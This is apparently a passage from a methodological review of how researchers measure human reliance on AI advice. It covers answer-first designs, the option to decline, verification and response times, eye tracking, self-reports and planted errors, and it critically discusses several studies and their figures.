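Asking for a first answer may change what people do next, though all these measures assume it does not. A person who has committed to an answer may defend it, or she may have learned how hard the question is and welcome help. She may also put little effort into her first answer because she knows help is coming, in which case it doesn't show how well she would have done alone.

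Spillner and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning people to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion or to see it immediately. Answering first multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about 1.6. The researchers think people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's view. Everyone saw the same four wrong suggestions, so the result may not hold for other errors.

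Earlier studies suggested the opposite. According to Spillner and colleagues' summary, veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they answered first. Buçinca and colleagues found that answering first reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but their comparison group saw the advice immediately and with an explanation, so the two groups differed in more than the order of events.

Kokje and colleagues' last experiment also compared the two procedures. People's final answers matched a wrong AI verdict more often when they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them (2.82% of all decisions) than when the verdict appeared with the faces (2.12%). In the answer-first condition, people accepted wrong advice in 0.90% of decisions. In another 1.92%, they had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing any advice, so they were not prompted to reconsider. Comparing only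 0.90% with 2.12% would make answering first look better, because it leaves out these shared mistakes.

Kokje and colleagues report that people do better when they answer first, once cases where their first answer had the same mistake as the AI's are excluded. That comparison is unfair because the other condition must also include people who would have made the AI's mistake on their own, and they can't be identified and excluded without first answers. People who answered first did reject correct advice less often, and overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the two conditions.

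Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, object that answering first is artificial, since AI assistants usually offer help immediately and are supposed to save work. They instead alternated blocks of trials with and without help. Each of their 132 participants classified the same 256 distorted pictures in random order, 192 with an AI's help and 64 without. They could then compare, for any picture, people who had help and people who did not.

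Participants did better with the AI than without it, even when it was less accurate than they were. They got feedback after every picture and rated their confidence each time, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that both may have helped them use the AI well. If so, this experiment too may have changed the behaviour it was studying, but in a different way.

Comparing separate trials with and without the AI shows how much it changed people's answers on average. It cannot show whether a particular person switched on a particular picture, because nobody classified the same picture under both conditions. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues planned to estimate these switches with a model of each person's unaided choices and confidence. Calculating RAIR and RSR requires the first answer or a good estimate of it.

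Researchers who use a two-step design can measure how much it affects behaviour by randomly assigning some participants to see the AI's output immediately, then comparing how often the two groups submit the AI's wrong answers and reject its right ones. If the rates are similar, answering first probably had little effect on how people used the advice. If they differ, RAIR, RSR and *d*′ describe how people treat advice after answering alone, which may not be how they treat a chatbot that answers before they have thought about the question.

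## Declining to answer, verifying and other signs of checking

A person who suspects that the AI's answer is wrong may not have a better one. If she has to answer, she may submit the AI's answer anyway, as Ruth did, and her doubt won't show up as a switch or an override. She can act on that doubt if the researcher lets her answer "I don't know".

### The option to say "I don't know"

Researchers can make declining worthwhile by charging for wrong answers. If a right answer earns *g*, a wrong one costs *l* and declining earns nothing, a person should answer only when her chance of being right is above *l*/(*g* + *l*). In the earlier test of 15 questions, Nora was 73% sure of every answer, while Ruth was 80% sure of the eleven right answers and 55% sure of the four wrong ones. With a gain and a loss of 10 cents each, the threshold is 50%, so both would answer everything. If a wrong answer cost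 20 cents, the threshold would be 67%, and Ruth would decline the four questions the AI got wrong while Nora would still answer all 15.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro let people decline to answer in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone was asked the same six questions about visual details in films. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got them wrong. In Study 1a, people in the AI group could send it each question. In later studies, they saw wrong answers the researchers had recorded in advance, on request in Studies 1b to 3 and automatically in Study 4. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

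| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2, no rewards | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, rewards | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no rewards | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, rewards | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no rewards | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, rewards | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

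With access to the AI, people almost stopped declining to answer, whether they asked for its advice or were simply shown it. Rewards made them decline only slightly more often. The effect was clearest in Study 3, where a reminder of the payments appeared with every question, but even there people with the AI declined far less often than people without it. Rewards also made people ask for advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16%.

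Under these payments, people with the AI in Study 3 lost about 6 cents per question on average, and would have done better to decline every question. But answering may have made sense given how likely they thought they were to be right. In Study 2, which also asked for confidence, people with the AI and rewards were 73.5% confident on average, well above the 50% threshold. They seem to have answered because they believed the advice, not because they ignored doubts about it.

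Study 2 also had the least declining without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking for confidence had encouraged people to guess, and dropped the ratings from Study 3. Without AI or rewards, the rate of declining was 17% in Study 2 and 32% in Study 3. The two studies used different participants, so this is only a hint that ratings change behaviour. Declining is also an imperfect measure of doubt, because the researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining but counted a hesitant "green?" as an answer.

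### What a study with almost only wrong advice can show

People with the AI got fewer questions right than people without it, so its advice must have led some of them to give up answers they would have got right on their own. Their trust may still have been well calibrated, because the chatbots they knew may usually have been right. Someone with a chatbot that is right 80% of the time should hardly ever decline under these payments. People who knew that chatbots are weak on visual details in films should have kept declining, so the results suggest only that many people didn't know this.

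The effect of rewards is ambiguous too. When advice is nearly always wrong, following it less raises a person's score, whether they have spotted particular errors or merely become more suspicious. With an AI that was usually right, general suspicion would have lowered the score. Override sensitivity cannot distinguish the two explanations here, because measuring it requires correct advice as well as wrong advice.

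A better test of calibrated trust would give one group an AI that is right on most questions and another group one that is right on few, and let each group learn how often its AI is right. If trust is calibrated, the second group should decline more often. To also test error monitoring, the researchers could choose at random which of the AI's answers are wrong and see whether people decline more often on those than on the right ones.

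### Opening sources, recalculating and asking again

Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people who rejected the advice had looked the answer up. Opening a cited source, searching the web, redoing a calculation or asking the AI a follow-up question shows that a person sought something beyond the AI's first statement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* recommends tracking such verification, because frequent reliance with little verification may signal overreliance even when the usual measures look good. Relying on the AI with little verification may also be sensible if checking takes a lot of time or effort and the AI is good.

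People seem to rarely verify AI answers. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. A click is weak evidence of checking, since a person can open a page without reading it. Still, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on the AI, although some overreliance remained.

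Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to record the pages people opened. Their 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions, with a chatbot's answer shown beside each one. The chatbot was right on three of the six, chosen at random. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a web search or visit any other site. Some people always checked and others never did. Whether people checked depended more on their perceptions, such as how much they trusted chatbots, than on the answer they saw.

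(The researchers treat this trust as something people brought with them, but they measured it after the questions, so the experiment itself may have affected it.)

The extension also recorded where people looked, and links from the chatbot made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages they opened. People who consulted another AI were more accurate, but people who searched the web were not. A likely reason is that Yazan and colleagues chose the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so someone who searched diligently could find the same mistake and become surer of it. Checking an answer helps only if the source is unlikely to contain the AI's error.

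This study probably overstates how often people check. Participants knew that the extension was recording their tabs, and a search button was always on the screen. The researchers also excluded people who had agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. Some of them may have been careless about the study, but heuristic deference would look much the same.

Follow-up questions are weaker evidence, because the AI that made the error also supplies the reply. Ren had 342 students attempt 24 reasoning tasks. Two groups could consult ChatGPT after giving a first answer, and one also had to consider three questions before deciding, including what would make them reject its recommendation. The two groups had almost the same number of exchanges with ChatGPT per task (2.34 and 2.41), but accepted 62.4% and 39.7% of its wrong advice. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026)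 similarly found that explanations written by a language model increased reliance and were associated with poorer error detection.

Recalculating is more informative because the result can contradict the AI. But people can do it in their heads, where no log will record it.

People who monitor an AI for errors would verify more when it is wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded link clicks and searches and found this pattern when the interface showed uncertainty for the answer as a whole, but the displayed uncertainty may have prompted the extra checks. The display with the most agreement with the AI was not the one with the least verification, so neither agreement nor verification can be used as a measure of the other.

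### Response time

Response time can rule out some kinds of checking. Someone who submits the AI's answer two seconds after a long explanation appears has not read the explanation, though she may have recognised the answer as right. A slow response can come from checking, but also from slow reading, distraction or indecision.

Ren's students spent an average of 86.4 seconds on each task with ChatGPT alone and 104.7 seconds when they also had to consider the three questions. The slower group accepted less wrong advice, but responding to the questions could account for all of the extra 18 seconds, so the added time doesn't show that they did more checking.

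Other studies found slower responses alongside worse reliance. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people deliberated longer when the stakes were higher, but tended to abandon more of their correct answers after wrong advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people responded most slowly when explanations were extremely persuasive. Explanations in general made people follow the AI more, largely on items where it was wrong. The timer started only once the whole explanation had appeared, so response times excluded the time it took to display the text.

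Some of the time people take to respond may also have nothing to do with the AI's answer. In a spatial task with augmented-reality displays, *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) found longer response times with one display than with another. When people worked without AI, this difference was no longer reliable once the researchers subtracted the time spent finding the options.

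Experts can check quickly. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* cites a study in which shorter interpretation times were associated with higher accuracy at every level of training. A cardiologist may reject an AI's reading after one glance at the right part of the trace.

Comparing each person's own times on right and wrong AI answers avoids much of this trouble. If a researcher randomises which answers are wrong and keeps the explanations equally long, a person who is slower on the wrong ones has probably responded to something in them. She may still have found the answer puzzling without noticing the error, so her final answers matter too.

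### Eye movements

Eye tracking can show whether a person looked at the evidence or only at the AI's verdict. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied 56 people with clinical training, from medical students to attending physicians. Participants judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, with an AI recommendation that was wrong on six. Half the participants could open a card that said where to look on the X-ray and what to look for. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how often each participant's gaze moved between the recommendation and the image, and how long they looked at the image.

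| When the AI was wrong | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze switches between AI and X-ray | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Seconds looking at the X-ray | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Followed the AI, no recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Followed the AI after a recorded check | 11.3% | 12.5% |
| Rejected the AI after a recorded check | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| Rejected the AI, no recorded check | 33.9% | 31.5% |

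(The second and last percentages in each column follow from the other two and the overall rejection rates of 51.2% and 56.5%.)

A "recorded check" meant zooming in, inspecting part of the image or opening the card. Without the card, about two-thirds of the correct rejections involved no recorded check. The people who made them had presumably looked at the X-ray and disagreed with the AI, which a click log cannot record. For the same reason, the 37.5% who followed wrong advice without a recorded check did not necessarily follow it blindly. Opening the card also counted as a check, and only one group could do it, so the gaze figures are a fairer comparison.

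In Han and colleagues' study, people switched their gaze more often and looked at the image for longer when the AI was wrong than when it was right. But the wrong recommendations were always for the same six X-rays, which may have been harder. The researchers adjusted for difficulty, but only with their own rough rating.

Gaze also cannot show what someone understood. Han and colleagues warn that frequent switching may reflect uncertainty or a demanding interface, and that neither switching nor looking time proves that a person verified anything. The pattern of gaze can be more informative than the amount. In the research on electrocardiograms, experts looked earlier at the critical parts of the trace, and one study found that accurate readers needed fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze).

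### Asking people about the AI's influence

A simpler approach is to ask people whether the AI influenced them. After each task, Ren's students rated four statements, such as "The AI advice influenced my final answer." These ratings correlated weakly (0.24) with whether a student's final answer matched ChatGPT's, but more strongly (0.51) when students had considered the three questions first.

Students may already have chosen some of the matching answers themselves, so the weak correlation does not show that they were unaware of the influence. Ren had the students' first answers, so comparing the ratings with actual switches would have been fairer.

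Ren also concludes that students underestimated their reliance, but the method cannot establish this. It compares each student's reported and observed reliance with the averages for both AI groups combined. The differences must therefore average zero across the two equal-sized groups, yet the paper reports group averages of −0.22 and −0.02. Other figures also conflict. If students with ChatGPT alone had matched its recommendation on 59% of tasks and accepted 62.4% of its wrong advice, they could have got at most about 51% of the tasks right, not the reported 72.4%. The self-awareness results need replication before anyone builds on them.

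Researchers should also ask about influence before giving any feedback. After learning whether they were right, students tended to credit themselves for right answers and blame ChatGPT or the difficulty of the task for wrong ones.

Memory adds a further problem if the question comes later. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), 184 people proposed solutions to problems such as plastic in the oceans, thinking of some ideas themselves and copying others from a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, either alone or with the chatbot. A week later, they saw the sentences and said where the idea and the wording had come from.

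| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Confidence about its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 80.0 |
| Person | With chatbot | 64.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | With chatbot | 79.3% | 78.9 |

When people had written up the chatbot's idea in their own words, they usually remembered the idea as their own. Their answers were less accurate than a coin toss, but they were still 80% confident. In the two mixed cases, people were about equally confident in their right and wrong memories, so a confidence rating could not have identified the mistakes.

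Zindulka and colleagues tested memory for ideas after a week, not awareness at the time, so their results apply mostly to surveys and interviews that ask people how much AI contributed to past work. The results also don't show whether anyone checked the chatbot's ideas, since a person can remember that an answer came from an AI and still have accepted it without checking it.

### When errors are rare

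All these signs of checking are most useful when a researcher can compare right and wrong outputs, which requires enough wrong ones. If a chatbot is right 98% of the time and a participant uses it for 40 questions, she will see 0.8 errors on average. She has a 45% chance of seeing none and a 36% chance of seeing exactly one, in which case her measured detection rate can only be 0% or 100%.

A participant would need about 1,000 questions to see 20 errors. Even then, if she caught ten, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Testing more people helps estimate the average detection rate, since 500 participants with 40 questions each would see about 400 errors in total, but it doesn't show which participants are good at catching errors.

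Researchers therefore plant errors. Han and colleagues made a quarter of the recommendations wrong because they thought that making half of them wrong would lead people to treat the AI as unreliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which established the system's credibility. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The review warns against generalising these numbers to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

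Planting errors also lowers the accuracy that calibrated trust should match. If ten of the 40 answers are wrong, the chatbot is right only 75% of the time. A user who has learned from long experience to expect it to be right 98% of the time will look overconfident by 23 points, although her trust was well calibrated until the experiment began. The mammogram study widened this gap by design, since ten correct suggestions in a row are a good reason to expect the next to be correct.

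The right amount of checking also changes with the error rate. Suppose a check catches half of the errors and never makes the person reject a right answer. It then adds an average of 0.01 right answers when 2% of answers are wrong, and 0.125 when 25% are. Someone who sensibly skips checks in daily use should therefore check in the experiment, if she notices the higher error rate. At the lower rate, a check that also made her reject 1% of the right answers would lose her almost as many points as it gained.

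One compromise is to plant a single error late in a long run of genuine answers. With 40 questions, this lowers the chatbot's expected accuracy only from 98% to about 96%. Testing 400 people this way yields 400 planted errors, which is enough to estimate how often people catch a mistake when they expect few, but not to judge any one person. To judge individuals, researchers have to plant many errors and give people a fair chance to learn the new accuracy, for example by stating it in advance, as Küper and colleagues did.
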